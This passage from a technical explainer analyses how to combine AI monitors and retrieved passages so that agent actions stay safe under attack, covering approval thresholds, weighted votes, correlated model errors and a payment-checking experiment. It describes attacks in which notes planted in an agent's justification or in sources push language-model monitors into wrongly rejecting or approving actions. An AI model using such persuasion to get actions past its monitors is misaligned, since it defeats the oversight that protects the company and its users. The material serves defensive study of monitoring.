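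In tests by Quan and colleagues without any attack, RobustRAG lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 11 percentage points on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, and by 21 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, found a similar contrast without attackers. On single-fact trivia questions, isolation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 29.8% to 79.6%, because reading several documents at once had confused the model. Stronger models gained nothing. On 100 questions that required several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14% when it read everything together and 12% with isolation and a simple vote. It scored 30% when the software first rated the documents and gave the model the highest-rated ones together, but that would again let one corrupted document influence how the model reads the rest.

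RobustRAG can put several passages in each group, which helps only if the related facts land in the same group. With larger groups, the method also tolerates less corruption. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and two corrupted passages can spoil half of them.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question into single-fact questions and applying RobustRAG to each. The agent would first ask who must approve deletions, then who owns the customer database. This may also improve the search. According to *DeFT-RAG* (2026), a single search found all the necessary passages for only 7% of three-step questions in one dataset, because some passages can be found only once an earlier fact is known. But each step adds a chance of error, and a wrong first answer sends the next search to the wrong documents. If two steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent,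 both are right only 81% of the time.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Isolation prevents one passage from influencing another, but it cannot make the passages independent. If three of the ten passages reprint the same false press release, its claim can reach a threshold of 3 even though only one source was wrong. The designer must either set f to 3 or merge the copies before counting.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles closely matched an article from another outlet. It also tested language models on false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of these claims when shown one report and 90% when shown three identical reprints.

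To decide what counts as a copy, we have to trace where the evidence came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls the ultimate origin of a source's support for a claim its "evidence root". Two articles based on one press release share a root, while two reporters who each gathered facts at the same event have separate roots.

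Software can merge many copies automatically, but a rule that only counts the remaining sources is still fragile. The detector that Metales and colleagues used recognized 92% of lightly edited copies. If an attacker sends ten such copies, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The rule counts each missed copy as another source, so the attacker gains by sending more. The detector recognized none of the copies that language models had reworded. Another test, which checks whether a later report adds any new names or figures, caught 91% of phi4's rewordings but only 17% of the articles that journalists had adapted from a shared source.

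Merging works better when a model then judges the remaining evidence. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting false claims into real articles. When phi4 saw every report, it accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. When it saw only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the copied claims and 14% of the reworded ones, or 34% if the rewording included invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Neither detector helps when two outlets agree on a false story and write it up separately, because there is no copy to find.

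## How many monitors must approve an action?

Monitors' verdicts are easier to combine than free text, because the software can count approvals and act when at least k of the n monitors approve, where k is chosen by the designer. Raising k makes it harder for corrupted monitors to push through a bad action but easier for them to block a good one.

Two monitors cannot protect the company against both wrong rejections and wrong approvals. In the backup example, the monitors are a rule engine and a language model. If the deletion needs approval from both, one wrong rejection blocks it, but if it needs approval from only one, a single wrong approval lets it through.

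### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

An attacker can often push a monitor toward one verdict but not the other. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this with 12 monitors that were built from small language models and checked payments proposed by an agent. The attacker planted notes in the agent's explanation of each payment. In the first experiment, these notes produced one wrong approval in 4,320 verdicts on fraudulent payments. On correct payments, some notes led 8 to 10 of the 12 monitors to reject.

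Suppose an attacker can fool up to *a* monitors, but only into approving bad actions, and up to *r* others, but only into rejecting good ones. The attacker also fully controls up to *b* other monitors, which can give either verdict. All remaining monitors judge correctly.

On a bad action, at most a + b monitors approve, so the rule is safe if k is greater than a + b. On a good action, at most r + b monitors fail to approve, which leaves at least n − r − b approvals. The rule is live if k is no greater than that. A threshold that meets both conditions exists only if a + b + 1 is at most n − r − b, or

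n ≥ a + r + 2b + 1

The number b counts twice because a fully compromised monitor can both approve a bad action and reject a good one. If every corrupted monitor is fully compromised, a = r = 0 and b = f, so the condition becomes n ≥ 2f + 1, the same limit as for the median. With exactly 2f + 1 monitors, the only safe and live threshold is f + 1, a simple majority.

No other rule can do better, for the same reason as with sensors. With only a + r + 2b monitors, a + b approvals and r + b rejections could come from a bad action that a + b monitors wrongly approved or a good one that r + b wrongly rejected. Zanolini proves that rules that weigh rejections separately or use deadlines cannot resolve this ambiguity either.

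With five monitors and a = 1, r = 3 and b = 0, a bad action gets at most one approval and a good one gets at least two, so requiring two approvals is both safe and live. A majority rule would require three approvals, so an attacker could block every good action by fooling three monitors into rejecting it. A designer who used a single limit f for both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections would have to set f = 3 and conclude that the task needs seven monitors.

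In this example, an action with two approvals and three rejections must be good, even though most monitors rejected it. It would take four rejections to prove an action bad. Under such a rule, a refusal is generally weaker evidence than an approval, because it may only mean that the attacker persuaded or silenced enough monitors.

With spare monitors, the designer can choose between thresholds. For eight monitors with a = 1, r = 3 and b = 1, the designer can require either 3 or 4 approvals. Requiring 3 stays safe no matter how many monitors the attacker fools into rejecting, and requiring 4 stays live no matter how many the attacker fools into approving. Zanolini recommends relying on whichever limit the designer knows better. For the backup, adding a third monitor and requiring two approvals would protect the company against one compromised monitor.

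### When honest monitors make mistakes

The inequality assumes that a monitor is always right unless an attacker interferes, but real monitors also make mistakes on their own. Suppose each of three monitors catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent. The software could require approval from all three monitors, at least two, or at least one.

The chance of catching a bad action is 1 − 0.1³ under the first rule, 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 under the second, and 0.9³ under the third. Replacing 0.9 with 0.05 and 0.1 with 0.95 in these formulas gives the share of good actions blocked. The last two columns show what happens if one monitor stops flagging anything, perhaps because an attacker controls it.

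| Blocks if | Bad actions caught | Good actions blocked | Caught, one monitor silent | Blocked, one monitor silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor rejects | 99.9% | 14.3% | 99% | 9.75% |
| A majority reject | 97.2% | 0.7% | 81% | 0.25% |
| All monitors reject | 72.9% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

When all three monitors work, the choice between the first two rules depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Letting any monitor block an action catches another 2.7% of bad actions but also blocks another 13.5% of good ones. If 1% of proposed actions are bad, the stricter rule is worth using only when a missed bad action does at least about 500 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Deleting a company's only complete backup might be that harmful, but sending a routine email would not be.

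The silent monitor disables the third rule. It also makes the majority rule worse than a single working monitor, because both remaining monitors must now catch the bad action. The first rule still catches 99% of bad actions, but a monitor that rejects everything would make it block every good action, while the majority rule would block 9.75% of them.

With three monitors, two can outvote a compromised one only if both are right. With five, the majority is still right if one monitor is compromised and another makes a mistake. At the same error rates, a majority vote of five catches 94.8% of bad actions when one monitor approves everything, and blocks 1.4% of good ones when one monitor rejects everything.

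### Weighting monitors by their accuracy

Some monitors are more accurate than others, so it seems wasteful to give them equal votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse the best way to weight them when their errors are independent and good and bad actions are equally common. If monitor i is right with probability pᵢ, its vote gets the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

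The rule adds the weights of the approvals, subtracts those of the rejections, and approves the action if the result is positive. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

The ratio pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) is the monitor's odds of being right. A monitor that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, and one that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. When monitors are independent, their odds multiply. Three 80% monitors that agree have combined odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, so the 99% monitor should overrule them, but a fourth raises the odds to 256 to 1, which is enough to overrule the 99% monitor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why a vote weighted by log odds gives the right answer.

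When all monitors are equally accurate and miss bad actions as often as they flag good ones, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a majority vote, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes. If the two error rates differ, approvals and rejections need separate weights. For the monitors in the table, a rejection multiplies the odds that the action is bad by 18 (0.9/0.05), while an approval multiplies the odds that it is good by 9.5 (0.95/0.1).

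The share of bad actions matters too. If 1% of actions are bad, two rejections and one approval give odds of (1/99) × 18² / 9.5 that the action is bad, or a probability of only about 26%. Whether to block it then depends on how the harm of allowing a bad action compares with the harm of blocking a good one.

With these weights, one 99% accurate monitor outweighs three 80% accurate monitors combined, so an attacker who controls that one monitor decides every outcome. A rule that counted votes equally and required two or three approvals would tolerate one compromised monitor out of the four, if the others made no mistakes. A monitor's weight reflects its past accuracy, which does not limit what it can do once an attacker controls it.

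Weights estimated from a short record are especially risky. A monitor that passes all of its 20 tests has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives it infinite weight. For poorly tested monitors, Berend and Kontorovich also study the weight pᵢ − 1/2, using the estimated accuracy. This weight cannot exceed 1/2, so the three 80% monitors, with a combined weight of 0.9, would outvote the 99% monitor at 0.49. The rule makes less use of one excellent monitor, but it also gives less power to an attacker who controls that monitor.

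No choice of weights removes the basic limit. Zanolini proves that if the attacker may choose any monitors, up to the assumed numbers, a safe and live weighted vote exists only when n ≥ a + r + 2b + 1, and equal weights achieve this. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* explains that the best rule under attack depends on which sensors are corrupted and how often they reverse their reports, which a designer rarely knows. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) reports that once half the sensors are corrupted, even the best rule may do no better than ignoring them all and relying on prior probabilities.

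Weighting can still help against attacks that resemble earlier ones. In Zanolini's second experiment, each monitor's log-odds weight came from its accuracy on a training set that included attacks, so easily fooled monitors counted for less. On new attacks, the weighted vote blocked 7.4% of correct payments, compared with 57.1% for a majority vote, and both let through almost no fraud. But when the attacker could pick the most damaging attack against each rule, the weighted vote blocked 60% of correct payments and the majority vote blocked all of them.

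*Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) assumes from the start that some experts may be adversarial. It finds that the best rule for minimizing absolute error is a truncated mean, which is related to the trimming filter. For more general kinds of reports, it finds that even the best rule is vulnerable to adversarial experts.

### Bounding risk without assuming independence

Monitors built on similar models may well make the same mistakes, so multiplying their error rates can greatly understate the risk. If three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of them. If they always miss the same actions, all three miss 10%. A majority vote misses 2.8% of bad actions when errors are independent, but it can miss up to 15%, more than any single monitor, if every bad action missed by one monitor is also missed by exactly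 one other.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate this kind of worst case while an agent is running. Their software intercepts each tool call, works out what would follow from it, and calculates the highest probability of a policy violation that the known error rates allow. It blocks the call if that probability exceeds a limit.

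Suppose an agent uses a tool to redact private data from file A, combines the result with file B and emails it to a supplier. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A contains private data and a 20% chance that B does. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Private data leaks if A contains it and redaction fails, or if B contains it.

- If the errors are independent, the first route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%.
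- In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is private, which gives the first route a probability of 0.1. The two routes also never coincide, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%.

A policy that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would therefore allow the email under the first calculation and block it under the second. The gap between the two calculations can be much larger. Running the same redaction tool twice leaves the failure rate at 10%, rather than cutting it to 1%, if the tool misses the same name both times.

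Keeping the probabilities until the end also avoids an error caused by converting each one to a yes or no. If two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing secret information, a filter with a 50% cut-off for each message passes both, even though the chance that at least one contains a secret is 59% if the two chances are independent and up to 70% otherwise.

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The answer may be higher than the true worst case but is never lower.

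In tests on sequences of shell commands, the method took about 0.2 seconds on average. It blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the limit, and no others. A method that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the actions above the limit, depending on where the limit was set. However, the tests used randomly generated error rates and treated the exact worst-case calculation as the correct answer. They therefore show that the approximation is accurate, but not that the software would prevent real leaks.

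The guarantee also assumes that attackers do not cause the tools' errors. It covers an attacker who knows the policy and the failure rates and plants instructions that mislead the agent, but not one who makes the redaction tool fail more often. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that the assumption holds if the tools receive only trusted inputs or resist the changes an attacker can make, but they test neither condition. If the attacker can make redaction fail every time, the worst-case risk in the example rises from 30% to 100%.

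If an attacker might control a tool or monitor, a designer can set its failure probability to 1. The calculation then treats that component as corrupted and uses probabilities only for ordinary mistakes. This is safe, but it may leave too few reliable components to approve any action.

Long tasks cause a similar problem. If each of 100 files has a 1% chance of leaking private data, the chance of at least one leak is 63% if the errors are independent, but can be as high as 100% if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can drift towards 100% over a long run, and the software would then block everything unless it had more information about how the errors are related.

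### When an agent needs 3f + 1

The limit of 2f + 1 assumes that one combiner receives every verdict and that all monitors judge the same action. It can fail when several combiners act separately, because a corrupted component may equivocate, which *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) defines as making conflicting statements to different participants.

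Suppose the company keeps old backups at two sites and may delete either one, but not both. Each site has its own combiner, which deletes its backup after two of three monitors approve. A corrupted agent asks one honest monitor to approve deletion at the first site and the other to approve deletion at the second. Each request is acceptable on its own, so both monitors approve. The third monitor is compromised and approves both requests, so each site receives two approvals and the company loses both backups.

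Four monitors and a threshold of three prevent this. Any two groups of three monitors share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. If each honest monitor approves only one of the two deletions, the deletions cannot both get three approvals. In general, two groups of k monitors share at least 2k − n members, which must exceed f. The rule must also work when f monitors refuse to approve, so k can be at most n − f. Putting k = n − f into the first condition gives n − 2f > f, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

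The same number applies when the combiners must exchange information and some of them may be corrupted. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proves this for computers that must all end up with the same list of one another's values. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault.

Suppose the third of three computers sends "approve" to the first and "reject" to the second. When the first two exchange the messages they received, the first cannot determine whether the third sent conflicting messages or the second is misreporting what it received. The second has the same problem. Further rounds of messages do not help, because the corrupted computer can keep its messages to each of the others consistent.

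With four computers, two rounds are enough. Each computer first sends its own value to the others, then passes on what it received. Suppose the fourth is corrupted and sends "approve" to the first two and "reject" to the third. After the second round, each honest computer has the same three reports of the fourth's value, two of "approve" and one of "reject", so all of them record "approve". If the fourth is honest and another computer lies about the fourth's message, two of the three reports are still correct. The honest computers therefore have the same list of values, and they reach the same decision by applying the same rule to it. Tolerating f corrupted computers takes f + 1 rounds.

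An honest source can also cause disagreement if its value changes between readings. Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a clock as it advances, so that one gets the old time and the other the new time. Two combiners that query a busy database a second apart could disagree in the same way.

Preventing equivocation reduces the number of participants needed. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) explain in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* that 2f + 1 participants are enough if they share a broadcast channel that delivers each message identically to everyone. Digital signatures also help, because a corrupted computer cannot misreport what an honest one said. In the three-computer example, the first two could exchange the signed messages and see that the third had signed both "approve" and "reject".

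Clement and colleagues prove that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, preventing equivocation does not reduce the number of participants needed unless they can also forward messages in a form that others can verify. Correia, Veronese and Lung describe systems that need only 2f + 1 participants because they add small trusted components that restrict what a corrupted computer can do.

A single agent can usually avoid the larger requirement. In Zanolini's design, the agent submits each action once to a trusted program, which sends identical copies to all the monitors and counts their signed verdicts. Because the agent cannot show different actions to different monitors and only one program makes the decision, a + r + 2b + 1 monitors are enough for checks with a factual answer. When honest monitors may disagree, such as on whether an email is appropriate, several separate combiners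 would again have to meet the 3f + 1 condition to guarantee that they all reach the same decision.

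## What if several monitors are fooled together?

A company could meet the 2f + 1 condition with five monitors and f = 2 and still lose its backup because of one false entry in the migration log, if three of the monitors read that log. The condition is correct, but the designer chose f as if the monitors would fail independently. Monitors that share a model, a training history or a source of evidence can fail together, and f alone doesn't show which ones.

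### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would have matched only a third of the time. Part of the gap probably arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but shared errors are just as harmful whatever their cause. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Replacing weak monitors with strong ones should therefore reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to coincide.

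Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 examples, the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the examples. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some examples being harder than others. The vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 examples, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such example.

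Kohli converts the average correlation ρ between two models' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0, every vote counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. For these nine models ρ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. A hundred models with the same correlation would give only about 2.5. Better ways of combining the votes, including weighting them by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual result and the result expected from independent models. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But the effective number of votes was just as low, at 2.0, when the models had to pick the better of two responses.

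Choosing monitors from different model families seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it helps so little. If two monitors wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A more accurate monitor is often a better choice than one that is merely different. Suppose each of two monitors accepts 20% of false claims and their correlation, ρ, is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each monitor's error rate to 15% with ρ unchanged reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues also found that lower correlation helped only a little when they used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open models. Pairing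 models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A designer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by showing two monitors a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the copy is complete" and "the copy is incomplete". If both monitors accept both claims, they share an error. This method misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

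Correlations between pairs of monitors don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of bad actions, and each pair misses 2% together. If the shared misses always involve all three monitors, every rule that relies on their verdicts lets those 2% through. If they never involve all three, a majority vote misses 6% of bad actions, but letting any monitor block an action catches all of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, finds that pairwise correlations understate how often all the models fail at once by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions. When all the models fail, a rule that selects one of their answers cannot be right.

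### Listing the monitors that can fail together

Zanolini replaces the limit f with a fail-prone system, a list of the sets of monitors that one attack or fault may fool together. The attack or fault may fool all the monitors in a listed set or only some of them. The usual limit is the special case in which the list contains every set of f monitors. The idea comes from 1990s research on distributed computing.

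The kernel rule uses this list to combine the verdicts. It approves an action only if no listed set contains every monitor that approved it. The rule is safe because only fooled monitors approve a bad action, and they all belong to one listed set.

The rule is live if no two listed sets together cover all the monitors. On a good action, the monitors outside the fooled set approve. The rule would block the action only if those monitors all belonged to a second listed set, but then the two sets would together cover all the monitors, which the condition rules out.

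If two listed sets together cover all the monitors, no rule can be both safe and live. In the backup example, a rule engine reads the migration log and a language model reads a file listing. If a third monitor also reads the log, a false log can fool both log readers, and a misleading file listing can fool the language model. When the log readers approve the deletion and the language model rejects it, the copy could be incomplete and the log false, or the copy could be complete and the file listing misleading. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any rule must either allow the deletion in both or block it in both. If the third monitor read the storage inventory instead, each listed set would contain one monitor, and requiring two approvals would be safe and live.

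A list can also show that a panel is safer than a count suggests. Suppose seven monitors check the deletion. Five read the log, one reads the inventory and one queries the new copy. A false log would fool five monitors, so f would have to be 5 and the 2f + 1 condition would require 11 monitors. But the kernel rule works with these seven, because no two of the three sets cover them all. Here the rule requires approvals from at least two monitors that read different sources.

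Both a list and a limit can become outdated during a task. For example, if monitors can see one another's verdicts, others may copy one wrong approval, and the number of corrupted monitors can then exceed any limit f that a designer set in advance.

### A grid where no vote works

Suppose a company builds nine monitors by running three model families on each of three sources. An attacker can fool all three monitors from one family with text that works on that family. The attacker can also fool all three monitors that read one source by falsifying that source. The table shows an attack on family A and source 1.

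| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Family B | fooled | correct | correct |
| Family C | fooled | correct | correct |

The attack fools five of the nine monitors, so a majority vote approves a bad action. Requiring six approvals would prevent this, but the attacker could then use the same five monitors to reject a good action, leaving only four to approve it. To be both safe and live, a rule must reject an action approved by only the five fooled monitors and accept one approved by only the four correct monitors, so no threshold on the number of approvals works.

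Giving the monitors different weights doesn't help either. There are nine attacks, one for each combination of a family and a source, and each monitor is fooled in five of them. Averaged over the nine attacks, the fooled monitors hold 5/9 of the total weight, so at least one attack fools monitors that hold at least 5/9 of it. The rule would have to refuse that group and accept the remaining monitors, even though they have less weight.

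The kernel rule works because its result depends on which monitors approve. It rejects the five fooled monitors because they all lie inside one row and one column, and it accepts the four correct monitors because no single row and column contain them all. Even three approvals are enough if they come from three different families and three different sources. The covering condition also holds, because two attacks reach at most two rows and two columns, which leaves at least one monitor that neither attack fools.

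A larger grid can make voting work again. With four families and four sources, the same kind of attack fools only seven of 16 monitors, so a threshold of eight or nine approvals is safe and live. The kernel rule gives the same protection with nine monitors.

### Separate lists for approvals and rejections

The previous section set separate limits on wrong approvals and wrong rejections, because an attack often works in only one direction. Zanolini also separates the two, using two lists. One contains the sets of monitors that an attack can fool into approving a bad action, and the other contains the sets it can fool into rejecting a good one.

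A safe and live rule exists exactly when no set from the first list combines with a set from the second to cover all the monitors. Zanolini calls this the cross-cover condition. It is easier to meet than the condition for a single list, because two sets from the second list can cover all the monitors without harm. Only one of those sets rejects any given good action, so the remaining monitors can still approve it.

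The kernel rule then needs only the first list. It approves an action unless all the monitors that approved it belong to a single set that an attack can fool into approving. The rule therefore stays safe no matter how many monitors an attacker fools into rejecting. The second list is needed only to check that the rule is also live.

Suppose four model families each read three sources, giving 12 monitors. A false record in one source can make its four readers approve a bad action. A planted note can make three families reject a good action, leaving only three monitors to approve it. A threshold on the number of approvals would have to refuse four and accept three, which is impossible. Weighting the monitors doesn't solve this. Under any weights, the readers of at least one source hold a third or more of the total, and at least one family holds a quarter or less, so a bad action can still get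 more weight than a good one. Requiring approvals from at least two sources would refuse the bad action and accept the good one, because the four fooled monitors all read the same source and the three remaining monitors each read a different one.

### Twelve monitors checking payments

Zanolini's experiments used a pool with this structure. An agent proposes to pay a supplier and attaches a written justification. The user's request names the supplier but not the account or the amount, so each monitor checks those against one of three sources, any of which is enough to check the payment: the invoice email, the supplier's record in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's web portal. The 12 monitors were separate copies of four small open models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma), with one copy of each model reading each source. The attacks were false records in a source and notes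 planted either in a source or in the justification, which all 12 monitors read.

The first experiment had 2,200 test cases and assumed a single list. A monitor counted as fooled by an attack if it was wrong in at least half of the cases where the attack appeared, and the monitors fooled by the same attack formed a set. Two sets contained all 12 monitors, which seemed to mean that no rule could be both safe and live, but the monitors in those two sets had rejected correct payments. The sets of monitors that had approved frauds were much smaller, and each consisted of the four monitors that read one source.

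Zanolini noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so tested it in a second experiment on 6,560 new cases with new attacks. Zanolini pre-registered this experiment, fixing the predictions and the criteria for success before running it. The pattern appeared again. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, all the monitors that wrongly approved read the same source.

Part of this result follows from the design, because a false record can reach only the monitors that read it. The experiment was needed to test whether notes in the justification could make monitors approve frauds regardless of which source they read, and the notes almost never did. The most successful note led the monitors it targeted to approve 8.3% of the frauds used to develop it.

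Notes that caused rejections were far more effective and worked across model families. The experiment included 38 such notes, each aimed at a single family or a pair of families. Ministral was the easiest to persuade, and every note led it to turn down half or more of the correct payments used to test that note. Seventeen notes had that effect on Qwen, nine on Llama and none on Gemma, the smallest of the four models. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, no note raised any model's rejection rate above 6.7%. Anthropic takes the same precaution by removing the agent's prose before its monitor reads a command.

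The table compares several rules on attacks that Zanolini had not used to choose their settings.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 monitors approve | 0% | 99.3% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| Best simple threshold (5 of 12) | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Kernel rule for one bad family and one bad source | 0% | 20.6% |
| Vote weighted by past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
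| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The two-source rule approved the same share of frauds as the best vote, but its rate of wrongly blocked payments was 6.5 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 9.8). The advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points in four tests where the attack notes targeted a family whose notes had not been used to set the weights. In three of the four, it was below the five points that Zanolini had set in advance as the minimum worthwhile gain.

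The kernel rule designed for the grid blocked 20.6% of correct payments because it guarded against an attack that makes a whole family of monitors approve a fraud, and that attack never succeeded. Listing more sets of monitors that might be fooled together is always safer, but each unnecessary set can reduce liveness.

The two-source rule approved 0.1% of frauds because of chance errors. A false record fools the monitors that read one source, and if a single monitor elsewhere makes a mistake, the approvals come from two sources. A stricter version, which requires at least two approvals from outside whichever source might be false, let no frauds through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. The simpler rule is probably better for payments that a bank can reverse, but the stricter one may be worth the extra refusals for a deletion that nobody can undo.

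Zanolini's experiment also tested which shared traits predict how often attacks fool both monitors in a pair. Reading the same source was a strong predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Belonging to the same model family (0.01) and making the same mistakes when there was no attack (−0.11) had almost no predictive value. The studies of correlated errors are therefore useful for estimating how often a panel will fail by accident, but a poor guide to what an attacker can do to it.

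### The note that fooled ten monitors

Zanolini had also predicted that the cross-cover condition would hold for the 12 monitors, so that some rule would be safe and live against every attack in the test. This prediction failed because one note aimed at Gemma made ten of the 12 monitors reject correct payments. The two that still approved them, one Qwen and one Gemma monitor, both read the invoice. A false invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud, so no rule can both accept their approvals of the correct payments and refuse their approvals of the fraud.

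Six other notes had been designed to break the condition by targeting two families at once, but none did. The note that broke it wasn't expected to, so a designer can't assume that a list based on past attacks is complete. When Zanolini replayed 18 notes from the first experiment, one fooled a set of nine monitors that wasn't on the second experiment's list. The two-source rule happened to hold because the three remaining monitors read three different sources.

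Adding a rule engine, a thirteenth monitor included in the pre-registered plan, restored the condition. The engine compares the payment's details with the accounting record. It doesn't interpret text, so a planted note cannot fool it. When the note fooled ten monitors, the rule engine and the two invoice readers still approved the payment, so the approvals came from two sources. With all 13 monitors, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote blocked 5.8%.

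A false record can fool a rule engine. Suppose a panel has one rule engine and two language models, each reading a different source. Only the rule engine approves when a note persuades both models to reject a correct payment, and the same can happen when a false accounting record makes the rule engine approve a fraud. Because the votes are identical, no rule based on them alone can approve the correct payment and reject the fraud. With two rule engines and one language model, one note or false record leaves two monitors correct, so requiring two approvals is safe and live.

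If the attacker can falsify one record and persuade every language model on the same payment, the panel needs three rule engines, each checking a different independent record. In general, tolerating b false records takes 2b + 1 such engines. The language models then add nothing to the guarantee, and Zanolini accepts that nobody would need them for payments with fully structured records. But an invoice is an email, and finding the amount in it requires reading the text. A rule engine also can't check an action with no fields to compare, such as a message or a change to a program, or notice that a payment matching every record is a duplicate.

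### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Zanolini repeated a sample of the first experiment with the larger models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, this time without pre-registration. A separate copy of each model read each of the three sources. The copies gave wrong verdicts when their own source contained a false record. The only other error came when a planted note led Gemini to block one correct payment. A simple vote is enough with monitors like these, since approving a payment when any two of the three readers approved made no errors on the test attacks. Requiring all three to approve blocked about 31% of correct payments, because a false record in one source made its reader reject the payment.

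DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, was as easy to persuade as the small ones. Notes in the justification made it reject 45% of the correct payments they targeted. All three DeepSeek monitors read the same justification and had the same weakness, so no way of combining them restored liveness. Even the best rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments. In a small sample, letting the model reason before answering reduced the rejections caused by notes in the justification from 14 of 39 to none, but notes in the source then led it to approve all 15 frauds, up from four.

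These attacks were written for the small models, so Zanolini also tried notes aimed at Claude Opus 5.5. In one run, the notes changed none of 640 verdicts. In another, no fraud got through, but Claude rejected 11 of 320 correct payments. All 11 contained a stray line that gave no instruction but looked like a trace of tampering. In a follow-up test, Claude rejected 30% of correct payments that included this line, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected none.

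A two-source rule can keep much of this caution from blocking correct payments, because the caution affects only the monitors that read a suspicious source. Suppose a rule engine reads the accounting record and approves every correct payment, while two cautious models read the invoice and the portal, both of which look suspicious. If each model independently rejects 30% of correct payments, the two-source rule still allows 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of them. Requiring all three approvals would allow only 49%.

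All these results come from one synthetic task and cover only the attacks that Zanolini tried. The sources were designed to be independent, whereas a company's records are often drawn from one another. Zanolini also rewrote the monitors' instructions before the attacks began, because Llama had approved six of 20 ordinary frauds when reading the accounting record. The new instructions may explain why the small models so rarely approved frauds afterwards.

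The greatest uncertainty is whether persuasion can cause wrong approvals in other tasks. Zanolini cites work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which persuasive text made monitors of coding agents let harmful actions pass. If one note can fool monitors that read different sources, approval from two of them no longer proves that an action is good.

### Counting causes of failure

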